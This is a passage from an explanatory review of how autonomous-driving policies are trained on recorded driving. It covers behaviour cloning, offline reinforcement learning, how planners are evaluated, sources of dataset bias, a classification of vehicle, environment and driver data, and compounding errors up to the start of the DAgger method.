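# Training data for driving policies: its sources, its defects and their effect on safety

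## How a driving policy is learned from recorded driving

A driving policy is the software function that turns an automated vehicle's observations into a planned path or a control command, such as an amount of steering or braking. Engineers can write this function by hand, but increasingly they record people driving and train a neural network to output roughly what the driver did in each recorded situation. The network learns the errors and gaps in the recordings along with the drivers' skill. This approach goes back to ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that mapped images of the road to steering commands. In 2016, PilotNet did the same with a modern network and steered a car on real roads. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the development from these two networks to present systems, many of which take in several camera views and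 a route and output a path for the next few seconds.

### Decisions between perception and control

The software of an automated vehicle usually has three layers, which *How Do Autonomous Vehicles Decide?* (Malik, Khan and colleagues, 2022) calls perception, planning and control. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) to work out what is around the car and how far away it is. Planning, or decision-making, chooses the car's next action. Control carries out that action using the steering, throttle and brakes. When a car comes up behind a slow lorry, perception measures the lorry's distance and speed, planning determines whether to brake or overtake, and control carries out the manoeuvre.

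For a long time, engineers wrote the middle layer as a set of rules. The usual form is a finite state machine, a list of states such as "follow lane" or "wait at junction" with a condition for each switch between them. Tartan Racing, the team that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars, arranged such machines in a hierarchy. The runner-up used thirteen states, some for normal driving and some for exceptions. Malik and colleagues credit these methods with being simple, reliable and easy to inspect, since an engineer can look up the rule that made the car brake. However, the number of transitions grows quickly as states are added. A machine that can react to anything needs a transition from every state to every other, or 156 for thirteen states, and it still has no rule for a situation that nobody wrote down.

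Engineers fit a learned policy to recorded driving instead of writing its rules by hand. They call a system end-to-end if the learned part covers everything from the sensors to the planned path. The industry has not settled on how much of the system should be learned. *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, identifies Tesla and the London start-up Wayve as companies that take the end-to-end approach. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also uses end-to-end learning but combines it with maps and hand-written rules, and told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". In a mixed system like Waymo's, a rule can sometimes block bad behavior that the network learned from its data.

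### Copying the demonstrator

The simplest way to fit a policy is behaviour cloning: supervised training to reproduce the demonstrator's action for each recorded observation. The demonstrator is whoever produced the driving, and the ego vehicle is the car whose driving was recorded (later, the car that the policy drives). Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write the dataset as a set of triples:

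$$D = \{(o_i, c_i, a_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $o_i$ is an observation, $c_i$ a route command such as "take the next left", and $a_i$ the action that the demonstrator took. The command is needed because the same view of a crossroads can come before a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another. A network given only the view could not tell which turn to make, and the action with the smallest squared error would lie between the two. In Codevilla and colleagues' work, the observation is one camera image plus the car's speed, without which the network cannot learn when to speed up or slow down. Their demonstrator was a program in a simulator, with access to the exact state of the scene. In other datasets, the demonstrators are human drivers.

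Training then looks for the policy whose actions differ least from the demonstrator's, summed over all the examples:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

The policy is $\pi$, its parameters are $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures the difference between two actions. Codevilla and colleagues use the absolute difference because it correlates more strongly with good driving than the squared difference does.

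Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 12 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the driver brakes at 3 m/s². The observation contains the two speeds and the gap, or an image history from which the network can estimate them. The command is "stay in lane" and the action is −3. If a half-trained policy outputs −1, this example adds |−1 − (−3)| = 2 to the sum, or 4 if $\ell$ is the squared difference. The training program adjusts $\theta$ slightly to move the output towards −3, then goes on to other examples.

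That 2 does not measure how dangerous the policy's action is. If the policy held its −1 m/s² and the lead car kept its speed, the two cars would touch after four seconds. A policy that output −5 m/s² would also add 2 to the sum, but it would never come closer to the lead car than 9.5 metres. Behaviour cloning measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, so the sum reflects danger only to the extent that the demonstrator's actions do.

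*From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses about 200,000 nine-second scenarios from Waymo's public motion dataset, sampled ten times a second. Each observation lists the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn, the fifteen nearest road users, points along the nearby lanes and crosswalks, ten points of the route ahead, and signals and stop signs. The action is an acceleration between −10 and +8 m/s² and a steering angle. "Recorded" actions can be estimates rather than measurements taken at the pedal or the wheel. Guillen-Perez calculated these from how the car's recorded state changed between one moment and the next, and clipped the results to the allowed range to deal with noise.

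Many policies output a path, and a separate controller operates the car's controls to follow it. Guan and colleagues explain that this is because software can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it, which is harder with a bare steering command. These policies learn in the same way as those that output controls, but they copy recorded positions instead of recorded controls. Guan and colleagues also point out that a logged path is an imperfect target because it records what one driver did on one occasion, and a slightly slower or wider path may have been just as good.

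Behaviour cloning is still the usual starting point. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) calls it the most common way to train end-to-end policies, and Guan and colleagues call it the most scalable, because logs of human driving are plentiful, unlike trials of dangerous encounters.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of a policy's actions rather than how closely they match the demonstrator's. The reward in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) combines a term for staying close to an expert's path with a large penalty for hitting something, leaving the road or leaving the route. Under such a reward, the policy that braked at −1 in the example above would receive the collision penalty, and the one that braked at −5 would not.

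Public roads are a poor place for a policy to learn by trial and error, and photorealistic simulators take a great deal of computing. Offline reinforcement learning avoids both by using a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The training program uses these records to estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the records. For example, if no driver in the data accelerated towards a stopped lorry, no record would correct a falsely high estimate for doing so.

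*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) describes a less obvious gap of the same kind. Suppose the logs contain many cases of a car pulling out into traffic, but in all of them the driver behind slowed down. Pulling out then looks well covered, even though the logs contain no case where the driver behind kept going. Offline reinforcement learning makes a policy less dependent on the demonstrator's choices, but the policy still depends on which situations were recorded.

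Policies trained on the same recordings can differ in how well they drive. Guillen-Perez compared behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning, using the same data and the same type of network, and tested the resulting policies in simulation on 1,000 scenarios they had not seen. The reinforcement-learning policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best cloned policy and had less than a seventh of its collision rate. This is one comparison in one simulator, and the reward supplied information that the cloned policy never received, such as a penalty for closing too fast on the car ahead. Even so, the result suggests that the dataset alone does not determine how well a policy can drive. Current practice tends to combine the approaches. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of imitation and a second that refines the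 policy with rewards, with comparisons between better and worse driving, or with a stronger policy as teacher.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The cheapest test of a finished policy is to lay its planned path over the one the driver took. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points of the two paths. With $p_i$ for the recorded points and $\hat{p}_i$ for the planned ones, *Learning Orientation Field for OSM-Guided Autonomous Navigation* (2025) defines it as

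$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p_i - \hat{p}_i \rVert_2$$

Take a path of three points, in metres ahead of the car and metres to its left:

| Point | Recorded | Planned | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0.5) | 0.5 m |
| 2 | (20, 0) | (20, 1.0) | 1.0 m |
| 3 | (30, 0) | (29.1, 1.2) | 1.5 m |

The ADE is (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.0 metre. A plan that strayed by the same amounts to the right would have the same ADE, whether there was an empty shoulder or a row of parked cars on that side. Yang and colleagues also note that two plans can lie equally far from the recorded path even if one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

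This kind of comparison is an open-loop test. The policy receives a recorded observation and outputs a plan, which the test program scores. The next observation comes from the recording, whatever the plan was. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it observes next. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes the two by what moves the other cars and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both the other cars' movements and the observations come from the log. In a typical closed-loop test, an algorithm moves the traffic and the simulator generates the observations. DriveE2E itself combines simulated observations with traffic that replays its recorded paths, so the other cars do not react if the ego vehicle cuts in front of them.

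A driving policy can do well on one test and badly on another. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined six released driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that judges short plans made from logged frames, and their plans succeeded there on 86 to 95 percent of turns. When all six drove for themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36 percent of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100 percent. In a logged frame the car is always where a competent driver put it, but a policy that drives has to continue from wherever its last action left the car, and small errors can grow from one moment to the next. Guan and colleagues note that closed-loop tests, in which the policy controls the car, also have faults, because simulators differ from real roads, results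 vary between runs, and the computing is expensive.

### Wrong records and missing ones

Recordings can make a policy drive badly in two different ways. One is through poor data quality. Data quality is how accurately and completely the recordings and labels describe what happened. In the earlier example of a car 12 metres behind another, if a faulty sensor logged the rear car's speed as 10 m/s instead of 15 m/s, the data would show two cars moving at the same speed and the rear one braking firmly for no apparent reason. A policy fitted to enough such examples may brake hard while following steady traffic, with other drivers close behind. Behaviour cloning offers little protection against these errors because it treats every record as correct, and *A survey of decision-making and planning methods for self-driving vehicles* lists sensitivity to noise in the training data among the method's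 weaknesses.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the driving in the dataset and the driving that the policy must do, or should do. For example, a fleet with perfect sensors might record for a year in a city where it never snows. A policy trained on these logs learns to start braking at distances that suit dry asphalt, which may be too late on packed snow. Correcting this bias requires recorded or simulated winter driving; recalibrating the sensors or recording for another year in the same city would not help. An accurate recording of a driver who habitually follows too closely is also biased, because the policy should not drive that way. Selim and colleagues warn that a policy trained by imitation can inherit such habits.

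In *A Survey on Datasets for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicle*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2023) write that learned methods outperform hand-written rules in some complex scenarios, but that their performance is "restricted by the datasets used to train and test the algorithms". This claim covers both what a policy can learn and what testing can show about it. Wang and colleagues give it as a reason for surveying datasets and do not measure the restriction. By their count, the datasets for decision-making grew from about one hour of driving to more than a thousand within fifteen years, so if the restriction still holds, a shortage of hours is unlikely to be the only cause. In Guillen-Perez's comparison, the training method also affected the result, so evidence for the claim has to come from experiments that change the data and keep the method the same. The defects a recording can have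 also depend on what the signal describes, and Wang and colleagues sort datasets on that basis into data about the vehicle, the driving environment and the driver.

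## Vehicle, environment and driver data: datasets classified by source

Every dataset that Wang and colleagues survey contains driving decisions, such as paths, control values or labels like "turn left". They sort the datasets by what else is in the recording. Vehicle data describe the motion and machinery of the ego vehicle, environment data describe the road and the other people on it, and driver data describe the person at the wheel.

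Engineers use these signals as inputs, labels or context. A signal is an input if the policy receives it while driving, and a label if the training program compares the policy's output with it. Engineers use context signals only to choose or interpret recordings. The effect of an error depends on how the signal is used. A wrong speed used as an input gives the policy false information about the situation. A wrong brake reading used as a label trains the policy to respond incorrectly, even if its inputs are accurate. A wrong drowsiness score used as context could leave a tired driver's trips in the training set.

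### Vehicle data

Wang and colleagues divide vehicle data into status, manipulation and internal data. Status data give the car's position, speed, acceleration and yaw rate (how fast its heading changes). They come from a satellite receiver, wheel-speed sensors and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. Manipulation data record how the driver used the controls, including the steering wheel angle and the accelerator and brake pedal positions. Internal data describe the machinery between the controls and the wheels, such as engine speed, gear and brake-line pressure. A logging computer can read manipulation and internal data from the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. Wang and colleagues consider vehicle data more convenient to collect than environment or driver data, but harder to analyse.

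In their account, status data usually serve as input and manipulation data as the label, with internal data as an occasional extra input. They think the driver's manipulations suit end-to-end training better than the path alone, because the policy must ultimately control steering, throttle and brake. Many newer systems nevertheless learn from the path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset in which the car's positions over the past four seconds are an input and its positions over the next five seconds are the label. Status data can therefore be either input or label, depending on whether they describe the past or the future. A path carries over more easily from one vehicle to another. Pressing the accelerator a fifth of the way down has different effects in a small electric car and a loaded van, but a path that shifts two metres to the left is the same for both.

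All twelve vehicle datasets in the survey's table contain status data, seven add manipulation data and only three add internal data. nuPlan, a large dataset for testing planners, is in the status-only group. According to *ReDrive* (2026), it holds about 1,200 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, but only 120 of those hours include the full set of camera and lidar recordings. A2D2, from Audi, adds the driver's use of the controls. DDD20, with 39 hours, is one of the three that also have internal data. It extends DDD17, which logged engine speed, torque into the transmission, fuel consumption and gear. Both pair these signals with an event camera, whose pixels report only changes in brightness and so capture fast motion without blur. Neither has lidar or radar, which Wang and colleagues consider necessary for a complete driving system.

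D2CAV is the third dataset with internal data. Its makers found that most datasets contain far more of some manoeuvres than of others, so they had people drive an even mix of turns, lane changes, decelerations and other manoeuvres. This mix gives a policy more examples of the less common manoeuvres but misrepresents how often they occur, since most everyday driving is lane-following. Wang and colleagues write that the balance mimics reality, but in the same survey they describe imbalance as the normal state of driving data. They also find D2CAV's range of scenarios limited.

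According to the survey, the main weakness of vehicle data as a whole is the lack of a standard. Every manufacturer puts different signals on the bus, and there is no agreement on which ones a decision-making dataset should contain. For example, the Udacity dataset logs how far the driver pressed the brake pedal, while HDD, a dataset made for studying driver behaviour and its causes, logs brake pressure. Training one policy on both requires converting one quantity into the other, and the conversion depends on the car. Published descriptions can also be inconsistent. The survey's table lists no internal data for A2D2, but its text says that A2D2 records everything on the bus, including the pressure of the brake valves.

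### Environment data

Most environment data come from cameras and lidar on the ego vehicle. Of the 25 environment datasets that Wang and colleagues tabulate, 22 have camera images, 16 have lidar and only two have radar. Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* that cameras capture colour and texture but perform poorly in darkness, rain, fog and glare. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely, but its points become sparser with distance and fog degrades them. Radar works well in bad weather but has much lower resolution. A camera-only dataset can therefore include a foggy drive in which the driver braked for something barely visible in the images.

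Decision-making software in a layered system usually cannot work from raw images or lidar points, so dataset makers add annotations. Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- Boxes in the camera view mark where each vehicle, pedestrian or other object appears in the image. They are the most common kind, in 20 of the 25 datasets, because software can now draw many of them automatically.
- Bird's-eye states give the position and motion of each road user as seen from above. Twelve datasets have them.
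- Lane-level maps, often called high-definition or HD maps, show the lanes and the drivable area. Fifteen datasets include one.
- Behaviour labels name what a road user is doing, such as turning or changing lanes. Only eight datasets have them, and in 2023 most still came from human annotators.

A planner takes bird's-eye states and maps as inputs. If part of the system learns to predict where other road users will go, their later positions can also be labels. Boxes are mainly labels for perception. An end-to-end policy can do without all of these, and Waymo's end-to-end dataset has neither object annotations nor a map.

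Waymo Open Motion, for example, is built around bird's-eye states. It has about 570 hours of trajectories and a lane-level map, but instead of full camera images it includes only numerical summaries that a network computed from them. This makes it convenient for training a planner but, as Xu and colleagues point out, hard for outside researchers to use for end-to-end driving. INTERACTION uses drones and fixed sensors to record roundabouts and large junctions from above. HDD's main strength is its behaviour labels. Because a single label such as "left turn" discards most of what happened, its annotators described each event in four layers: the driver's goal, the behaviour, the reason for it and the area that needed attention.

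Since 2023, language models have taken over part of this work. In *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model that reads both images and text drafted an explanation for each driving decision, and human experts then checked it. Before corrections, the experts agreed with 85 percent of the drafts on the decision and 76 percent of those on alternative actions. The model had access to the path that the car went on to take, so it already knew the outcome of the decision it was explaining. *nuReasoning* calls the results explanations of observed decisions, not "recovered driver intentions". The same caution applies to HDD's layer of reasons, since an annotator who watches a video can only infer why the driver braked.

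Datasets also lack a common definition of an interaction between road users. Wang and colleagues found that some datasets count an interaction when two road users' routes conflict, others when there is a possible hazard, and others whenever other road users are nearby. The 77.5 percent of Waymo's scenarios classed as interactive therefore cannot be compared with a percentage from a dataset that uses another definition. Privacy rules also remove some information. For example, pedestrians' faces are blurred in several recent datasets, which can hide whether a pedestrian about to cross has looked at the car.

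### Driver data

Driver data cover attention, posture and physiological signals. Researchers record attention with either eye-tracking glasses or cameras above the dashboard. Glasses move with the head, so they keep working when the driver looks over a shoulder, but they can get in the way, especially for people who already wear glasses. Fixed cameras do not disturb the driver but cannot record the eyes when the head turns far to the side. Dr(eye)ve used glasses and recorded 555,000 frames with eight drivers, which would be about six hours of driving at 25 frames a second.

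Posture data come from cameras in the cabin. Drive&Act, for instance, combines colour, infrared and depth images and reconstructs the driver's 3D body position from three frontal views. Researchers collect such data mainly to determine whether the driver is watching the road and could take over from an automated system. This matters for partly automated cars but is a separate problem from learning to drive.

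The third kind, physiological data, includes heart activity, the skin's electrical response and brain activity measured through electrodes on the head. These signals can indicate stress, fatigue or mental load. Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use them to rate drivers and train driving policies on data from the better ones. They knew of no large public dataset for this purpose, mainly because few researchers had recorded physiological signals in sync with the car's data. Without synchronised recordings, researchers cannot match a jump in heart rate to the road event that caused it.

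A driverless car has no driver to observe, so its policy cannot take driver data as an input. The data can still serve as context or as an additional label. For example, a network that learns to predict where the driver looked may become better at picking out the parts of a scene that matter. Brain4Cars combines images of the driver with information about the road to anticipate what a human driver is about to do. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that driver data improve decisions, but a glance in the mirror can help predict a driver's next action without helping an automated car drive better. The case for collecting driver data on a large scale is plausible, but this example does little to support it.

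| Category | Kind of data | Usual source | Usual use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Status | Satellite receiver, IMU, wheel sensors | Input; later positions as label | nuPlan |
| Vehicle | Manipulation | CAN bus | Label | A2D2, HDD |
| Vehicle | Internal | CAN bus | Extra input | DDD20, D2CAV |
| Environment | Sensor recordings | Cameras, lidar, radar | Input | HDD, DDD20 |
| Environment | Camera-view boxes | Software and annotators | Label for perception | HDD, DDD20 |
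| Environment | Bird's-eye states | On-board sensors, drones, roadside units | Input; label for prediction | Waymo Open Motion, INTERACTION |
| Environment | Lane-level maps | Mapping from sensor data | Input | nuPlan, Waymo Open Motion |
| Environment | Behaviour labels | Mostly annotators | Label or context | HDD |
| Driver | Attention | Eye-tracking glasses, dashboard cameras | Context or additional label | Dr(eye)ve |
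| Driver | Posture | Cabin cameras | Context | Drive&Act |
| Driver | Physiological signals | Electrodes, skin sensors | Context | No large public dataset in 2023 |

Wang and colleagues found no driver dataset that covered attention, posture and physiological signals together. They also knew of none that combined attention or posture with vehicle and sensor data for the study of driver behaviour. Naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers make their ordinary trips in cars fitted with unobtrusive recorders, appear to be an exception to this second finding. *From Traditional to Autonomous Vehicles* (Masello, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 datasets of this kind. It describes these studies as simultaneously monitoring the car's manoeuvres, the driver's eye, head and hand movements, and the road, traffic and weather.

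These studies can also be very large. *CROWD* (2026) lists more than 88,000 hours of vehicle data for UDRIVE, a study in six European countries. That is about fifty times as many hours as it lists for the largest open self-driving dataset. However, researchers collected these recordings to study road safety, and Masello and colleagues name privacy, cost and intellectual property among the reasons why driving data are often hard to obtain. They do not include physiological signals in their description of what the studies monitor, so it does not contradict the first finding.

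### One left turn in three kinds of data

Suppose a driver in a country that drives on the right is waiting in the middle of a junction, without a green arrow, to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two oncoming cars are 30 and 135 metres away, both travelling at 15 m/s, so they will reach the crossing point after two and nine seconds. A pedestrian is walking across the side road the driver wants to enter. The driver lets the first car pass, waits another second for the pedestrian, and then takes four seconds to turn, finishing two seconds before the second car arrives.

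In the vehicle data, the speed is zero for three seconds. Then the driver releases the brake, turns the steering wheel and presses the accelerator, and the heading changes by 90 degrees in four seconds. Internal data would show the brake pressure dropping just before the car moved. These signals are enough to reconstruct the manoeuvre but not to explain the wait, because a car at a red light would produce much the same record for the first three seconds.

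The environment data supply possible reasons for the stop. The camera images show both cars and the pedestrian, with a box around each. The bird's-eye states give the distances and speeds a planner needs to calculate the intervals of two and nine seconds. The map shows that the turn crosses an oncoming lane and then a pedestrian crossing. An annotator using HDD's scheme might label the left turn as the goal, stopping as the behaviour, and the oncoming car as both the reason and the area of attention.

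That explains the first two seconds of the wait but not the third. By then the first car had gone, and the driver might have been waiting for the pedestrian or judging the gap before the second car. If an eye tracker shows that the driver was looking at the crossing, the driver was more likely waiting for the pedestrian. Gaze is better evidence than an annotator's guess from outside the car, but it isn't proof, because people can notice things at the edge of their vision and can look at things that don't affect what they do.

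The difference matters when a policy learns from many such turns. If the policy attributes the extra second to the second car, it will learn to hesitate at gaps the driver would have accepted. It may also fail to learn to wait for pedestrians, and this failure would show only when the oncoming lane was empty and someone was on the crossing.

Some newer datasets add information about turns that the driver did not make. Huang and colleagues label alternative actions in the same scene as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Here, pulling out in front of the first car would be unsafe, and waiting until the second car had passed would probably count as suboptimal. These labels are judgments by a model and human experts, however, because nobody observed the outcomes of the alternative actions.

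### Datasets released in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's Physical AI driving dataset is the largest of eleven that Huang and colleagues compare. NVIDIA reports 1,727 hours of data, in 20-second clips from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Every clip has camera and lidar data, and more than half have radar. *ReDrive* reports 306,152 clips, which would make 1,701 hours. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models*, updated in May 2026, reports 310,895, which matches the 1,727-hour total.

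The same NVIDIA page lists 80,000 hours of video and three million reasoning traces, which are written explanations of driving decisions, for the dataset. These figures cannot describe the public clips, because Huang and colleagues counted only 2,077 publicly available moments with reasoning labels as of October 2026. The larger numbers probably refer to material that NVIDIA has not released.

Waymo's end-to-end dataset is much smaller, because Waymo searched millions of miles of logs for rare situations and kept only those. It contains 4,021 segments, each with video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route command (straight, left or right). At 20 seconds each, the segments total 22.3 hours, the figure that Huang and colleagues use, although Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours. For part of the dataset, human raters scored three possible paths for the next five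 seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. These scores allow for more than one acceptable manoeuvre.

The self-driving car company Motional (2026) announced the release of nuReasoning on 8 September. The dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from several American cities. The stated total of about 105 hours matches the length of the 19,000 annotated clips, and the other 1,000 form a private test set. Each clip comes with camera and lidar data, a map, object annotations and the car's state.

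*PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 140 hours of data recorded from production cars, including Tesla, NIO and XPeng models, in seven cities in China and the United States. The dataset shows whether the human or the car's own system was driving at each moment.

An even larger release may follow. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses multi-camera footage from the company NATIX, recorded in 28 countries during the second half of 2025. NATIX is publishing the footage in stages, starting with 100 hours, and initially aims to release more than 2,000.

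| Dataset | Size | Where | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Physical AI | 1,727 hours | 25 countries | Cameras and lidar; radar in about half the clips |
| Waymo end-to-end | 22.3 hours | United States | Eight cameras, ego motion, route command, rater scores |
| nuReasoning | About 105 hours | United States | Cameras, lidar, maps, object and reasoning annotations |
| PAVE | 140 hours | China and United States | Four cameras, ego motion, driving mode |
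| NATIX | About 5,500 hours, in stages | 28 countries | Several cameras |

Developers combine such datasets with their own. The driving data for *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) come from nuPlan, nuScenes (an older dataset from Boston and Singapore), the NVIDIA dataset and a private collection. Xiaomi's cars record eleven camera streams, one lidar stream and the vehicle's state.

All of these are vehicle and environment data. None of the published descriptions mentions recordings of the driver's gaze, posture or physiological signals. The gap that Wang and colleagues described in 2023 remains in the large datasets for training driving policies. Researchers who study drivers may have since closed it in a smaller dataset, but training a policy would take many more hours of driving.

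### Where the categories overlap

HDD, DDD20, nuPlan and nuScenes all appear in the survey's tables of both vehicle and environment datasets. This overlap is expected, since almost any dataset fit for training a policy needs both the car's motion and its surroundings. The three categories work better for sorting signals than whole datasets. A developer learns more from knowing that HDD has manipulation data but no lane-level map than from knowing that it is a vehicle dataset.

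Even a single signal can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues count the steering angle as vehicle data when they discuss data collection, but they list the driver's operation of the controls as a kind of driver data when they discuss applications. Both classifications make sense, because the steering angle describes the state of the car and also records what the driver did. Drone recordings such as INTERACTION have no ego vehicle until a researcher picks one of the filmed cars for that role, and the car's position then changes from environment data to vehicle data. Waymo's rater scores and nuReasoning's labels for alternative actions fit none of the categories, because they assess decisions that nobody carried out.

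### Other ways to classify a dataset

The three categories omit some facts that affect what a policy learns, including who was driving. Li and colleagues classify KITTI, an influential German dataset from 2012, as human driving, but found that nuScenes and Waymo's perception, motion and end-to-end datasets mix human and automated driving without labelling which is which. A developer who applies behaviour cloning to such a mixture trains the new policy partly on an older policy's output, including its mistakes, and cannot filter that output out. PAVE does have the labels, but its "autonomous" mode includes driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. None of these labels indicates how well the human or automated system drove.

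Datasets can also be classified by the position of the sensors. Liu and colleagues sort 265 datasets into on-board, vehicle-to-everything (V2X), drone and other recordings. V2X data come from vehicles and roadside equipment that share their sensor data. On-board datasets became much more common between 2015 and 2020 and have since declined in number, while V2X datasets are increasing.

In the left-turn example, a lorry facing the ego vehicle might hide the second oncoming car. A drone above the junction would record that car's position, although neither the driver nor the ego vehicle's cameras could see it. Wang and colleagues count such coverage of blind spots as an advantage of bird's-eye data, which it is for predicting traffic. But a policy that learns from the drone's view and then drives with on-board sensors alone will have learned to rely on information that it no longer gets. It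 might assume that the lane is clear when it sees no car, and could drive worse even if every position in the dataset were correct.

Many surveys sort datasets by task instead. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018) does so for 45 public datasets, and *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024) uses three groups: perception and localisation, prediction, and planning and control. Sorting by task helps readers who already know which part of the software needs data, but researchers also use datasets for tasks other than the original one. Sarker and colleagues put KITTI under perception and localisation, whereas Wang and colleagues call it one of the two classic datasets for training path planners.

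Li and colleagues use a stricter test based on content. A perception dataset has raw sensor data but no continuous paths, a motion dataset has paths but no sensor data, and an end-to-end dataset has both. To count, a path must last more than nine seconds, with at least two points a second. Readers can apply this test without knowing why a dataset was made. Masello and colleagues rely largely on the stated research goal to separate naturalistic driving studies from self-driving datasets. This separation helps explain how surveys of self-driving data can miss recordings of drivers that road-safety researchers have had for years.

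The last distinction is between real and simulated driving. A simulator can produce every vehicle and environment signal for the left turn without measurement error, since the program sets the position of each car. It can also repeat the turn at night or in snow. VIPER, a synthetic dataset of about 254,000 video frames, includes night and snow scenes with labels that are exact down to the pixel. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on such images still have to overcome the difference between simulated and real scenes. The behaviour of the other cars is simulated too. If the program makes the second oncoming car slow down for every turn, the data will include no case of a driver who keeps going, however exact the labels are. The logs in Selim and colleagues' example have the same gap.

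## How small errors grow once the policy drives

Even exact recordings of good driving lack the positions that a car reaches after a mistake. Suppose a policy has learned to follow a straight lane from a driver who never strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre. If a small steering error at 15 m/s leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the lane, the car drifts about 26 centimetres sideways every second. After just over a second it is farther from the centre than the driver ever was, and the data contain no example of what to do there. The policy must extrapolate to produce a steering command. If that command does not correct the heading, a car 1.8 metres wide will cross the line of a 3.5-metre lane just over three seconds after the error.

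A covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. An unfamiliar city or a snowfall can cause one, but when small errors grow, the policy's own actions cause the shift, even on a road that the dataset covers well.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a linear model that learned to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, by predicting a person's steering from the screen image. The model's errors on new images were close to its training errors, so it had not just memorised the person's laps. Yet it failed three or four times a lap, however much driving the person recorded. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the recorded laps were nearly all alike and contained little about recovering from mistakes. It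 describes the same problem in a Super Mario game, where the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, where the program had never been.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a drive of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's average error rate on the demonstrator's own drives, meaning the share of decisions where it would act differently. The bound then follows in four steps:

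1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at decision $t$ of the demonstrator's drive. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
2. Until its first mistake, the policy is exactly where the demonstrator would have been. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
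3. The error rate gives no information about what the policy does after that mistake. In the worst case, it pays the full cost of 1 at that decision and at every later one, which adds $T - t + 1$. This is never more than $T$.
4. Multiplying each probability by its worst cost and adding up gives the bound, where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi^{*}$ the demonstrator:

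$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{*}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

For 30 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, $T$ is 300. With an error rate of 0.001, the policy would make 300 × 0.001 = 0.3 mistakes on average if mistakes did not compound. The bound is 300² × 0.001 = 90, as if the car spent 90 of its 300 decisions in the worst possible state. Over a minute, the first figure doubles to 0.6 and the second quadruples to 360. At 100 seconds the bound reaches 1,000, as if the car spent every decision in the worst possible state, so it places no useful limit on longer drives.

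A policy can come very close to the bound. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives an example in which all of the policy's errors on the demonstrator's drives fall on the first decision. With the numbers above, the policy gets that decision wrong with probability 0.3, enters a state that the demonstrator never visited, and stays there. The expected loss is 89.7. If mistakes were equally likely at every decision but still permanent, the expected loss would be about 41. Both figures assume that the policy never recovers, but a car 30 centimetres off centre usually can recover if the policy has learned how.

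### DAgger: labels for the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect data where the policy goes. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The demonstrator drives, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy from the recordings.
2. The policy drives. At each moment the demonstrator indicates what they would have done, and the computer records this action without carrying it out.
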